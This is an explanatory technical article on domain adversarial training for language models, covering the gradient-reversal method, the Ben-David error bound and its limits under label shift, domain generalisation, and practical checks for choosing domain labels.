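# Domain adversarial training for language models under distribution shift

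## What domain adversarial training is and what it is meant to fix

Domain adversarial training trains a neural network on one kind of data so that it also works on another kind. While the network learns its task, a second, smaller network learns to predict where each input came from, and the training procedure adjusts the main network to make this prediction fail. The hope is that a model whose internal features contain no information about an input's origin will behave the same way when the origin changes.

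Suppose a classifier learns to tell positive from negative book reviews, and a shop then uses it on reviews of kitchen appliances. *Using Multiple Sources to Construct a Sentiment Sensitive Thesaurus* (Bollegala, Weir and Carroll, 2011) compares reviews of both kinds. People praised books as "interesting" and "well researched". They praised a grill because it saved energy and its burgers were "delicious", and they complained of knives with spots of "rust". "Well researched" doesn't apply to appliances, and rust is not a common complaint about books. A model trained only on book reviews may therefore have no learned weight for "rust" or "delicious". Some terms, such as "high quality" and "disappointed", appear in both sets with the same meaning.

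The obvious remedy is to label some kitchen reviews, but each new type of product would need labels too. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) describes annotating data for every domain of interest as impractical. Unlabelled reviews are much cheaper to collect, and domain adversarial training is one of several methods that use them.

Each kind of review in this example is a *domain*, a source of inputs with its own distribution of words, topics, lengths and tones. A language, a dataset or a style of request can also be a domain. Book reviews are the *source domain*, which has labelled training data, and kitchen appliance reviews are the *target domain*, where the model has to work. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

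That last term covers several problems. *Label shift* is a change between domains in how common each correct answer is, as when nine in ten book reviews are favourable but only six in ten kitchen reviews are. The Amazon review collection that most of this research uses has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews for each product type, so accuracy on it doesn't show how well a method handles label shift. *Conditional shift* is a change in how features relate to correct answers. Bollegala and colleagues list "light" among the words of praise for electronics, but a reader who calls a biography light is probably criticising it. "Rust" is a simpler problem, since the word would be negative in any domain and is only missing from the source.

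### Three parts and a contest

*Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) described the method for a small network with one hidden layer. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky published a version for deep networks in 2015. The two groups then combined their work in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which was published in a journal in 2016. Both groups drew on earlier theory, which suggested that features are suited to transfer between domains when no algorithm can learn to tell from them which domain an input came from.

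The network has three parts. An *encoder* turns each review into a *representation*, a vector of internal activations, which had 50 or 100 numbers in the early experiments on reviews. A *task head* takes the representation and predicts whether the review is praise or a complaint. A *domain classifier*, the adversary, takes the same representation and predicts whether the review is of a book or a kitchen product.

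Each training step uses a batch that is half book reviews with ratings and half kitchen reviews without them. The encoder computes a representation of each review. The task head predicts ratings from these representations, but only its errors on book reviews count, since only those reviews have ratings to check against. The domain classifier predicts whether each review is a book review or a kitchen review. Training updates the task head and the domain classifier to reduce their own errors, and updates the encoder to reduce the task head's errors and increase the domain classifier's. To make the encoder increase the domain classifier's errors, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the domain loss's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The *adversary weight*, written λ, sets how strongly the domain loss affects the encoder. The domain classifier is not needed after training.

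Domain adversarial training can help the task head classify reviews containing a word like "delicious", even if it was never trained on a rating for one. Suppose one of the encoder's features responds to "well researched". The feature helps the task head, but it also indicates that the review is about a book, so the domain classifier comes to use it and adversarial training pushes the encoder to weaken it. A feature that responds to "high quality" is more likely to remain, because it is active in both domains. After many steps, the encoder's representations of the two sets of reviews should be mixed together. If reviews containing "delicious" often contain "high quality" as well, their representations will tend to be close to those of favourable book reviews, and the task head will classify them correctly.

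Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that outcome, though, because the domain loss depends only on how well the two sets of vectors overlap. Without kitchen ratings, no term in the training objective penalizes the encoder for placing a positive grill review among the complaints. A representation that has the same distribution in every domain considered is called *domain-invariant*, and it can still be useless. For example, an encoder that maps every review to the same vector defeats any domain classifier but erases the sentiment along with the origin. The task loss guards against this on the source side, which is why the size of λ matters. When λ is zero, the procedure is ordinary training. As λ grows, the encoder discards more of the information the task head could have used.

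Ganin and colleagues first showed the effect on a toy problem in which a network had to tell apart two interlocking crescents of points. The target points were rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network misclassified some of the rotated points, but the same network trained with the adversary classified them all correctly.

The effect was much smaller on real reviews. Trained on 2,000 labelled book reviews and 2,000 unlabelled kitchen reviews, the adversarial network classified 77.9 per cent of kitchen reviews correctly, against 77.8 per cent for the same architecture without the adversary. The test sets held between 3,000 and 6,000 reviews, so the difference amounts to three to six reviews. Across twelve such pairings of product types, the adversarial network did better in nine, tied in one and did worse in two. Its average gain was about 0.2 points, and its largest was 2.2 points (from DVDs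 to electronics). The paper's statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that the adversarial network was better.

### Adaptation and generalisation

In all twelve of those pairings, the training data included unrated reviews from the target domain. The domain classifier trained on them, and Ganin and colleagues also used them to choose λ and the other settings. This is *domain adaptation*, training with labelled source data and unlabelled data from a target domain known in advance.

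The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines *domain generalisation* as training on one or more source domains and then testing on *unseen domains*, with no access to target samples during training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, also restrict learning to source data. Strictly, a domain is unseen only if none of its data, labelled or unlabelled, was used to train the model or choose settings.

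This changes what the domain classifier predicts. If the sources are books, DVDs and electronics, it predicts which of the three a review came from, and the encoder learns features that do not reveal it. The definition in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) allows for a single source domain, but this form of the adversarial method needs at least two, so that the classifier has domains to tell apart.

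Anyone who claims that a model is robust to unseen domains needs evidence from generalisation. Adaptation aligns kitchen reviews with book reviews, and success shows only that the encoder could align two sets of data that were both available. It is not evidence about a third domain, such as garden tools. In generalisation, the training removes whatever distinguishes books, DVDs and electronics from one another, on the assumption that kitchen reviews differ from all three in similar ways. That assumption can easily fail. Words like "rust" and "delicious" hardly occur in any of the three sources, so the adversary has had almost no chance to shape how the encoder handles them. The only way to test the assumption is to hold out the kitchen reviews completely. The fair comparison is with *ordinary pooled training* (empirical risk minimisation), which minimises the average task loss over all the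 source data together, with no domain term. Without that comparison, a good score on kitchen reviews might come from the variety of the sources rather than the adversary.

An experiment tests adaptation if its domain classifier was trained on data from the test domain, however many source domains it uses. Wu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, trained on reviews of books, DVDs and electronics together and tested on reviews of kitchen appliances. Each of their domain classifiers compared one source with unlabelled kitchen reviews, so this was adaptation with three sources rather than generalisation.

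### The other adversarial training

On its own, the phrase "adversarial training" usually means something else, namely training on inputs that have been altered to make the model fail. Guo and Yu (2022), in *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models*, discuss both methods under the one heading of adversarial learning and give a formula for the altered input:

x′ = x + ε ∇ₓL(x, y)

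Here x is a review in numerical form, y is its correct label and L is the task loss. The gradient ∇ₓL points in the direction where a small change to the review raises the loss fastest, and ε is the size of the step. The model trains on the altered review x′ with the original label y, so it learns to give the same answer for inputs close to each training example.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the worst input close to a given one, using no second network or domain labels. It is meant to protect against small changes, malicious or accidental, that flip the model's answer. Domain adversarial training addresses a shift that needs no attacker, such as reviews coming from another department of the shop. Protection against one problem does not ensure protection against the other. A model may give steady answers under every small edit of a book review and still have learned nothing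 about rust on knives, and one misspelt word may change the answer of a model whose features are perfectly domain-invariant.

Domain adversarial training is easy to confuse with adversarial training on altered inputs because the terminology overlaps. In Wu and Shi's results, "AT" stands for domain adversarial training, while in Guo and Yu's formulas it marks the loss on altered inputs. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) presents a form of training on harmful inputs, though it calls the method Distributional Adversarial Training, which sounds related to domains. The two methods can also be used together, and Guo and Yu give a combined objective with a separate weight for each.

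### Where the adversary attaches to a language model

A domain classifier can take any of a language model's internal vectors as input. The choice of vector determines which of the model's weights the classifier can influence, because the reversed gradient reaches only the trainable weights used to compute that vector.

Domain adversarial training can be applied to a *soft prompt*, a set of trainable vectors placed before or among the input embeddings, often with the model's own weights frozen. Wu and Shi gave each domain its own soft prompt and fed the domain classifiers the representation at the position where the model fills in a missing word such as "good" or "bad". They also trained the model's own weights, so their results do not isolate the effect of the soft prompts. *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies gradient reversal to learnable prompt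 vectors in models that handle images and text, with the aim of generalising to unseen domains.

The version closest to the original design applies the adversary to the hidden states of a model whose own weights are fine-tuned for the task. Wu and Shi also tested this version on the book-to-kitchen example. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reached 89.05 per cent accuracy on kitchen reviews after fine-tuning on book reviews, and 89.55 with the adversary. With soft prompts, the figures were 92.75 per cent without the adversary and 93.10 with it. The older network scored 77.8 per cent under a different test procedure, so the comparison is rough, but changing the model plainly improved accuracy far more than adding the adversary did. Guo and Yu cite two studies that found domain adversarial training unstable and of little effect across domains when applied to BERT, a similar pretrained model.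 *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a later variant, a defence against jailbreaks and backdoors, which also trains a model against a classifier on its internal representations, but trains the two in alternating phases.

The adversary can also be attached to a *reward model*, which scores responses and learns from human preferences between pairs of them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adds two small output networks to one language model. One is a reward head that learns from labelled English preferences. The other is a *critic*, which outputs a score for estimating the distance between two domains instead of a domain label. The target data were the same kind of questions and answers in Korean, Thai or Chinese, without preference labels. This is also adaptation, because the training used text from the target domain.

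## What the theory guarantees and what it does not

Domain adversarial training grew out of a theorem about how far a classifier's error can rise when it moves from one domain to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the version that many later papers build on. It covers tasks with two possible answers, such as praise or complaint, and a known target domain with unlabelled examples. (Reward models output scores, so they need a theorem of their own, which comes with that application.) For a predictor h, the bound is:

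err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ* + sampling term

The left-hand side is the share of target inputs that h gets wrong. On the right, err_S(h) is its error on the source, d(S, T) measures how different the two domains are, and λ* is the best joint error. The last term accounts for estimating d from a finite sample. With high probability, the bound holds for every predictor in a chosen class at once, so it covers whichever one training produces.

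### The terms of the bound

The measure of difference is a version of the *H-divergence*. Let H be a set of classifiers that each answer 0 or 1. The H-divergence between domains S and T is

d_H(S, T) = 2 × max over h in H of |Pr_S(h = 1) − Pr_T(h = 1)|

Each classifier in H outputs 1 for some share of the book reviews and some share of the kitchen reviews. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares. If the classifier with the largest gap outputs 1 for 90 per cent of kitchen reviews and 20 per cent of book reviews, the divergence is 1.4, and the bound rises by half of that, 0.7. The divergence is 0 when no classifier in H can separate the domains at all, and 2 when one separates them perfectly.

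Ben-David and colleagues preferred the H-divergence to the more familiar total variation distance, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Estimating the H-divergence takes only unlabelled examples and a classifier trained to tell the domains apart. If the best such classifier is wrong on a share e of inputs, with equal numbers from each domain, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). This formula links the theorem to adversarial training, because an encoder that raises the domain classifier's error to 0.5, the level of guessing, lowers the estimated divergence to 0.

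The bound uses a slightly different class, HΔH, whose classifiers mark the inputs on which two predictors from H disagree. The proof shows why these disagreements matter. Let h be the trained predictor and h* the predictor in H with the lowest total error on the two domains.

1. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target.
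2. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the HΔH-divergence. This follows directly from the definition.
3. On the source, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, half the divergence, and the errors of h* on both domains. The errors of h* make up the best joint error:

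λ* = min over h in H of [err_S(h) + err_T(h)]

The sampling term is 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension of H, written d, is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on a representation of 100 numbers has a VC dimension of 101. For that classifier, with 2,000 reviews from each domain, as in the early experiments, and δ at 0.05, the sampling term is about 3.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about five million reviews from each domain.

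Large networks make these bounds even looser. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, observe that a neural network's VC dimension is the dominant term in any such bound, and they point to PAC-Bayesian bounds, a newer and much tighter family. In practice, the theorem guides what training should minimise, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will have a low error.

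### What training can lower and what it cannot

Training can lower two of these terms. Supervised training on labeled source data lowers the source error. The divergence falls when the encoder makes the domains harder to tell apart, which requires inputs from both domains but no target labels. Ganin and colleagues based their method on this interpretation of the bound, although they used a 2006 version that includes the full divergence, while the later version includes half of it.

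They noted that this reading needs a predictor that does well on both domains, which means a low λ*. The training objective has no term for λ*, and under the usual conditions it could not have one, because λ* includes the error on the target, which can't be computed without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ* is small. They write that if it is large, no classifier performs well on both domains, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target predictor.

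By definition, λ* is the smallest sum of source and target error that any predictor in the class can achieve, so a predictor's target error is at least λ* minus its source error. Suppose training drives both the source error and the divergence to zero. Ignoring sampling error, the target error is then at least λ* and at most λ*, so it equals λ*, which nobody measured.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed the case where a modest number of target labels are available and the model is trained on a weighted sum of errors, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. The gap between this weighted error and the true target error is at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ*). Putting half the weight on the target therefore halves this bound compared with training on source error alone, but adds sampling noise when target labels are few.

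The theorem also takes the inputs as fixed, which is a problem for methods that learn their representation. In domain adversarial training, the task head's inputs are the encoder's outputs, which change at every step, so the divergence and λ* must both refer to the final representation. Even if λ* is low on the original text, it may be high on the encoded text.

The word "light" is praise in a review of electronics but criticism in a review of a biography. A predictor that sees the whole review can learn both uses, since the other words reveal the kind of product. If an encoder removes every sign of the product, no task head can get both uses right, so the best joint error can be higher on the representation than on the original reviews. Sicilia and colleagues cite a result by Fredrik Johansson and colleagues that a non-invertible representation, one from which the original input cannot be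 recovered, always raises the best joint error. They add that it is unclear how much the error rises in practice.

The measured divergence can also be misleading, because the domain classifier estimates divergence for its own class of functions, while the theorem uses the divergence for disagreements between task heads. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which H contains only the two constant classifiers, so the divergence between any two domains is zero. A domain classifier that is too weak can therefore produce a low divergence even when the encoder has hidden very little domain information, so checking for leftover domain information requires separate methods.

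### A perfect alignment with the worst possible result

Zhao and colleagues built a small example in which everything that can be measured during training is perfect, but the model misclassifies every target input. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. All other inputs belong to class 0.

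One simple predictor handles both domains without error. It answers 1 for every number between −½ and 1½ and answers 0 elsewhere. So the best joint error is 0, provided that the class H contains intervals like this one. (If H contained only single thresholds, the best joint error would already be ½.)

Now let an encoder add 1 to every source number and subtract 1 from every target number. Both domains end up spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their distributions are identical, so every measure of divergence gives 0 and no domain classifier can beat guessing. The labels, however, now conflict:

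| Position after encoding | Source input and class | Target input and class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9, class 0 | 1.1, class 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1, class 1 | 1.9, class 0 |

The same conflict occurs at every position between 0 and 1. Any answer a task head gives there is right for one domain and wrong for the other. The source error and the target error therefore always sum to 1, and a task head with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

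None of this contradicts the bound. The source error and the divergence are both 0, but the bound also includes the best joint error, which the encoder has raised from 0 to 1. The bound is therefore 1, which doesn't restrict the target error at all.

A second encoder also adds 1 to every source number, but it replaces each target number x with 2 − x. The target again spreads evenly between 0 and 1, but in mirror image, so the labels now agree everywhere. The two encoders have the same divergence and the same source error, so the training objective does not distinguish them. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture, its starting weights and chance. A pretrained language model may well be more likely to start near a sensible alignment, because it already places words of similar meaning close together, but the theorem does not take this into account.

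*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) splits distribution shift into two amounts of information, which helps explain what went wrong in the example. Covariate shift is how much the representation reveals about the domain. Concept shift, which corresponds to conditional shift, is how much the correct answer reveals about the domain once the representation is known. If the two domains in the example are equally common, the original inputs have one bit of covariate shift, since a number's sign identifies its domain, and no concept shift. After the harmful encoding, they have no covariate shift and one bit of concept shift. The encoder has not reduced the total shift, only moved it to where a domain classifier cannot detect it. The paper finds that matching representations helps on new domains when label noise is low.

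Zhao and colleagues also proved a second upper bound, which replaces λ* with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Many papers assume this difference is zero, reasoning that a given input has the same correct answer in both domains. The assumption is often reasonable for whole texts, but the example shows that it can hold for the inputs and fail completely for their representations.

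### When harmful requests are more common in one domain

The interval example has no label shift, since each class makes up half of each domain. Label shift imposes a separate limit that no choice of encoder can remove.

Suppose a classifier flags harmful requests to a chatbot, and 10 per cent of source requests are harmful, compared with 50 per cent of target requests. If the representation is perfectly domain-invariant, the task head receives the same mix of vectors from both domains, so it flags the same share of requests, p, in both. The error rate in each domain is at least the gap between p and the share of requests that are harmful there. Whatever p is, the two gaps sum to at least 40 percentage points, so the source and target error rates must also sum to at least 40 percentage points.

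If the classifier makes no errors on the source, it flags exactly 10 per cent of target requests. Half of all target requests are harmful, so it misses at least four in five of the harmful ones. Setting p at 50 per cent allows the target error to reach zero but forces false alarms on at least 40 per cent of source requests.

The same reasoning covers partial alignment. If the flagged shares can differ by up to g between the domains, the errors must sum to at least 0.4 − g, and g is at most half the H-divergence for the class of task heads. When half the divergence is 0.4 or more, this argument doesn't force any error. When it is 0.1, the errors must sum to at least 0.3. Adversarial training aims to shrink this divergence, so it can raise the minimum total error.

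Zhao and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind. They use the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of a divergence that measures how far two distributions lie from their midpoint. Write Y for the correct answers and Z for the representation. If the distance between the domains' answers is at least as large as the distance between their representations, then:

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

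The proof uses the triangle inequality to combine two bounds. The predictions in the two domains can't be further apart than the representations are, because predictions depend only on the representation. Within each domain, the distance between the predictions and the correct answers is at most the square root of the error.

For the harmful requests, the theorem gives a much weaker bound than direct counting. The midpoint of 10 and 50 per cent is 30 per cent. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy of a 30 per cent chance is 0.881, and the entropies of 10 and 50 per cent are 0.469 and 1. The divergence is 0.881 minus the average of the other two, which is 0.147. With an invariant representation, the second distance is zero, so the errors must sum to at least half of 0.147, or about 0.07. Both bounds are correct, but the theorem's is looser because of the step through square roots, so anyone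 with a two-class problem does better to subtract the base rates. On the interval example, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the theorem gives 0 although the true sum is 1, so a problem with balanced classes can pass this test even when adaptation fails.

They also show that the limit still holds when each domain has its own encoder. They further claim that lowering the source error and the divergence "will only increase the target error" when the frequencies of the answers differ greatly between domains, but the theorem does not support a claim that strong. A lower bound on the total error constrains a model only when its error is near that bound. A model whose errors sum to 0.6 could align its domains completely and still improve.

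Their experiments fit a weaker version of the claim. They trained the original adversarial network on three digit-image datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) whose digit frequencies differ. In all four source–target pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose sharply within the first ten iterations and then drifted down, while source accuracy kept rising. Label shift would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary overfitting to the source or an encoder that slowly mismatches the classes. Further runs on artificially unbalanced data produced similar curves.

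### Aligning each class separately

If harmful requests are five times as common in the target domain as in the source, a good representation ought to reflect that difference. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a condition that allows for this, called *generalised label shift*. A representation satisfies it if the vectors of harmful requests have the same distribution in both domains, and so do the vectors of harmless ones, even if the proportions of harmful and harmless requests differ. A perfect classifier's output meets this condition whatever the proportions are, but violates plain domain invariance whenever they differ between domains.

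Under this condition, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the worst error rate on any single class in the source. Suppose the classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful source requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Both rates carry over to the target. The source error is then 2.3 per cent and the target error 3.5 per cent. They sum to 5.8 per cent, which is within the limit of 10 per cent and far below the 40 per cent minimum that full invariance imposes.

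To work towards generalised label shift, the adversary should compare the target with a reweighted source, in which each harmful request counts five times (50 divided by 10) and each harmless one counts five-ninths. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that any representation satisfying generalised label shift makes the target match this reweighted source. The weights can be estimated without target labels under further assumptions.

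A match doesn't by itself imply generalised label shift. It does if the representation falls into separate regions, one for each class, and each class stays in the same region in both domains. Checking this condition in the target domain requires target labels. The interval example violates it. The classes are balanced, so all the weights are 1 and the reweighted match is perfect, but class 0 occupies the lower half of the range in the source and the upper half in the target.

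Luo and Ren (2024) proved in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that, under label shift, no encoder can match both the overall distributions and the distributions within each class unless it has lost information about the classes. With two classes, such an encoder makes harmful and harmless requests indistinguishable. Luo and Ren also showed that matching each class is not enough on its own, because the joint distribution of representations and answers still differs whenever the answers differ in frequency. Adding the right class weights to this matching makes the reweighted source error equal the target error, which is 3.5 per cent in the example above. That error need not be small, and it stays above zero if the classes overlap in the representation.

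This result affects how to interpret an adversary's accuracy. Suppose an encoder separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly and aligns each class perfectly across domains. A domain classifier can still guess "target" for every harmful request and "source" for every harmless one. It will be right on the 50 per cent of target requests that are harmful and the 90 per cent of source requests that are harmless, which is 70 per cent overall on balanced batches. The correct adversary accuracy for this problem is therefore 70 per cent, and an accuracy of 50 per cent would mean that the encoder had discarded information the task needs.

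### Domains that training never saw

Everything so far assumes access to unlabelled target data during training. If the target domain is unseen, training can no longer lower the divergence between source and target. Training against an adversary that compares books with DVDs and electronics reduces the divergences between those source domains, which do not appear in the Ben-David bound.

Some assumption has to fill the gap. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, begin from the observation that for any fixed predictor someone can construct a distribution on which it does badly. No method can therefore promise a low error on every possible domain. They prove a guarantee for domains that lie close to a *mixture* of the sources, such as a collection that is 50 per cent book reviews, 30 per cent DVD reviews and 20 per cent electronics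 reviews. Their bound for an unseen domain U is:

err_U(h) ≤ Σ πᵢ errᵢ(h) + γ + ε + labelling mismatch

The πᵢ are the proportions of the mixture closest to U, and errᵢ(h) is the error on source i. The distance from U to that mixture is γ, and the largest divergence between any two sources is ε. The final term measures how much U's labelling rule differs from the sources' combined rule. The bound relies on a lemma that no two mixtures of the sources are further apart than the two most different sources, so aligning the sources also aligns all of their mixtures.

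Training can lower the source errors and ε. It cannot directly minimise γ or the labelling mismatch, because both depend on data from the unseen domain. Albuquerque and colleagues note that the mismatch vanishes if all domains share one labelling rule, but the domains must still share a rule after encoding, and the interval example shows that they may not.

In the most favourable case, the unseen domain is exactly a mixture of the sources and the labelling rule is the same throughout. The bound then reduces to the weighted source errors plus ε, but the ε is unnecessary because the error on a mixture is the weighted average of the errors on its parts. A model that is wrong on 6 per cent of book reviews, 8 per cent of DVD reviews and 10 per cent of electronics reviews is wrong on 7.4 per cent of the mixture above, and on no more than 10 per cent of any mixture of the three. Albuquerque and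 colleagues take the bound as a reason to shrink ε, but ordinary pooled training already controls the source errors, so the theory gives no reason to prefer adversarial training in this case.

Adversarial training would have to prove useful on targets outside the source mixtures, where γ dominates the bound. Kitchen reviews are a plausible example of such a target. If a detector for kitchen vocabulary fires on 80 per cent of kitchen reviews and on at most 10 per cent of reviews in each source, it also fires on at most 10 per cent of every mixture, because a mixture's rate can't exceed the highest rate among its sources. If the class of classifiers includes that detector, γ is at least 1.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.4 holds for any model, including one that answers at random. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) states more generally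 that generalisation to any possible unseen domain cannot be guaranteed unless the true distribution lies inside the set of source mixtures.

Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that diverse sources matter, because a wider spread makes a new domain more likely to fall near some mixture of them. This is good advice for pooled training too. They also report that their algorithm did well in settings where their assumptions probably don't hold. That result is encouraging for the algorithm, but the theory doesn't explain it.

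Sicilia and colleagues asked whether aligning sources with one another is justified when the target is unseen, and they generalised the bound in two ways. First, they fix the source weights in advance, as in real training. With fixed weights, the divergence between sources limits how much the error can change when the mix of inputs changes. Second, the reference set, from which the bound measures the target's distance, can extend beyond mixtures of the sources to every distribution that is no further from each source than the two most different sources are from each other. For example, if one source is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 4, a domain spread evenly from 1 to 3 is not a mixture of the two, but it belongs to this wider set.

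That extension also exposes a conflict. The size of the reference set depends on how far apart the sources are, and adversarial training brings them together. As the sources converge, the set shrinks and may no longer contain a target that used to be inside it, so one term of the bound falls while another may rise. Sicilia and colleagues proved, under smoothness assumptions and for two distributions, that a suitable gradient step reduces the divergence, so the shrinking is an expected part of training. Once the sources are perfectly aligned, all their mixtures are the same distribution, and the guarantee covers an unseen domain only to the extent that the encoder maps that domain to this distribution too. The unseen domain passes through the same encoder, so it may also move closer, but the training objective does not measure whether it does.

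Their justification therefore depends on two conditions. First, the best joint error between the target and each source must be small and must stay small after encoding, which they "simply assume". Second, the sources must stay varied enough during training for the target to remain near the reference set. To help keep the sources varied, they altered half of the training images with small gradient steps that made each image's domain easier to recognise while keeping the model's task prediction stable. They then trained against the adversary as usual.

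They tested this on two image collections, PACS and OfficeHome, each with four visual styles. Each run held out one style completely and chose its settings from the other three. The figures are average accuracies on the held-out styles, in per cent:

| Collection and network | Pooled training | With adversary | With adversary and altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
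| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |

The columns are in the order we would expect from the theory, and the gains on PACS, which has seven object classes, are larger than the gain on OfficeHome, which has 65. The adversarial versions also used an extra loss term on the entropy of the predictions, so comparing them with pooled training does not isolate the effect of the adversary. Not every held-out style benefited. With AlexNet, accuracy on photographs fell from 89.3 per cent under pooled training to 88.3 with the adversary, and the altered images raised it to 89.6.

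## Choosing the domains and the data

The domain labels determine what the model learns to ignore, because the domain loss does not distinguish harmless differences between domains from differences required for the task. Choosing these labels comes before choosing the adversary's size or weight.

Product category is usually a safe choice of domain for sentiment classification. Whether a review is positive rarely depends on whether it describes a blender or a book, although a few words, like "light", can be praise for one product and criticism for another. The choice of domains is riskier for a classifier that decides whether a chatbot should answer a question directly or refer the user to a professional, if its training questions come from a medical site and a casual forum. "Can I double it?" deserves a direct answer if "it" is a pancake recipe and a referral if "it" is a dose of blood thinner.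 If the encoder hides whether a question is medical, the classifier loses the information it needs to choose between the two responses.

### Four checks before training

1. List the candidate domains. These are all the ways in which the training inputs differ from one another or from the inputs the model will meet, such as website, language, topic, year or length.
2. For each candidate, count how often each correct answer occurs in each domain. If the frequencies differ widely, the domain partly gives away the answer.
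3. Check whether the domain changes the correct answer to the same input. One way is to have annotators label a few hundred inputs with the origin hidden, then show them the origin and count how many labels they change.
4. Find out whether unlabelled target data exist. If they do, the problem is domain adaptation, and if they don't, it is domain generalisation.

For the chatbot classifier, the result might look like this. All the figures are invented.

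| Candidate domains | Questions labelled "refer" | Labels changed on seeing the origin | Unlabelled target data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A / forum B | 12% / 14% | 1% | Yes | Suitable for an adversary |
| English / Spanish | 10% / 40% | 1% | Yes | Correct for label frequencies first |
| Medical / casual | 70% / 5% | 22% | Yes | Do not use as domains |
| Typed / transcribed speech | 12% / unknown | Unknown | No | Collect some speech, or find more sources |

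The English and Spanish row is the easiest to get wrong, because language doesn't change the right answer but may still predict it in this data. This would happen if the Spanish questions came from a helpline, where people ask about more serious things. An adversary that removes every trace of language would then also remove some of what distinguishes a serious question. In the extreme case, where every harmful request comes from one dataset and every harmless request from another, the domain and the label match exactly, and no method can remove one and keep the other.

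### When the source predicts the answer

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied what happens when such a link changes after training, which they call *provenance shift*. In one of their examples, a model finds mentions of drug abuse in notes from two hospitals. One hospital selected patients likely to have the problem for the training data, so most of its training notes mention drug abuse, but far fewer of its routine notes do. A model that has learned to recognise that hospital's writing style and to expect drug abuse there will report it too often in routine use.

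They reproduced this in six text datasets, each with two answers and two domains. They sampled the training data so that about 20 per cent of examples were positive in one domain and 80 per cent in the other, and reversed the figures in the test data. Each answer and each domain made up half of the data throughout, so only the link between them changed. They fine-tuned BERT with 18 training methods, tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, and repeated the best setting five times. The scores below are worst-group accuracies after the reversal, measured on the group the model handled worst. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

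| Task (dataset) | What separates the domains | Pooled training | Adversary | Adversary given the label | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse (SHAC) | Institution | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-Location) | Route of admission | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech (HateSpeech) | Synthetic text or forum posts | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-SubpopBench) | Patient's sex | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
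| Entailment (MultiNLI) | Fiction or other genres | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Mention of Black people | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Downsampling, which discards training examples until the domain no longer predicts the answer, beat pooled training by about 16 points on average. The adversary didn't beat downsampling on any dataset. The differences between the plain adversary and pooled training are mostly no larger than the variation between repeat runs, so the table is good evidence that the plain adversary didn't help but only weak evidence that it did harm.

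Tan and colleagues chose the study's settings by accuracy on validation data that had the same 20/80 link as the training data. A model gains accuracy on such data by using the domain, so this rule favours a weak adversary. On MultiNLI, the adversary weight it selected rounds to zero for both adversarial methods, so those two scores are little evidence of how a strong adversary would perform. Still, anyone without data from after the shift would face the same difficulty, and downsampling did well under the same rule.

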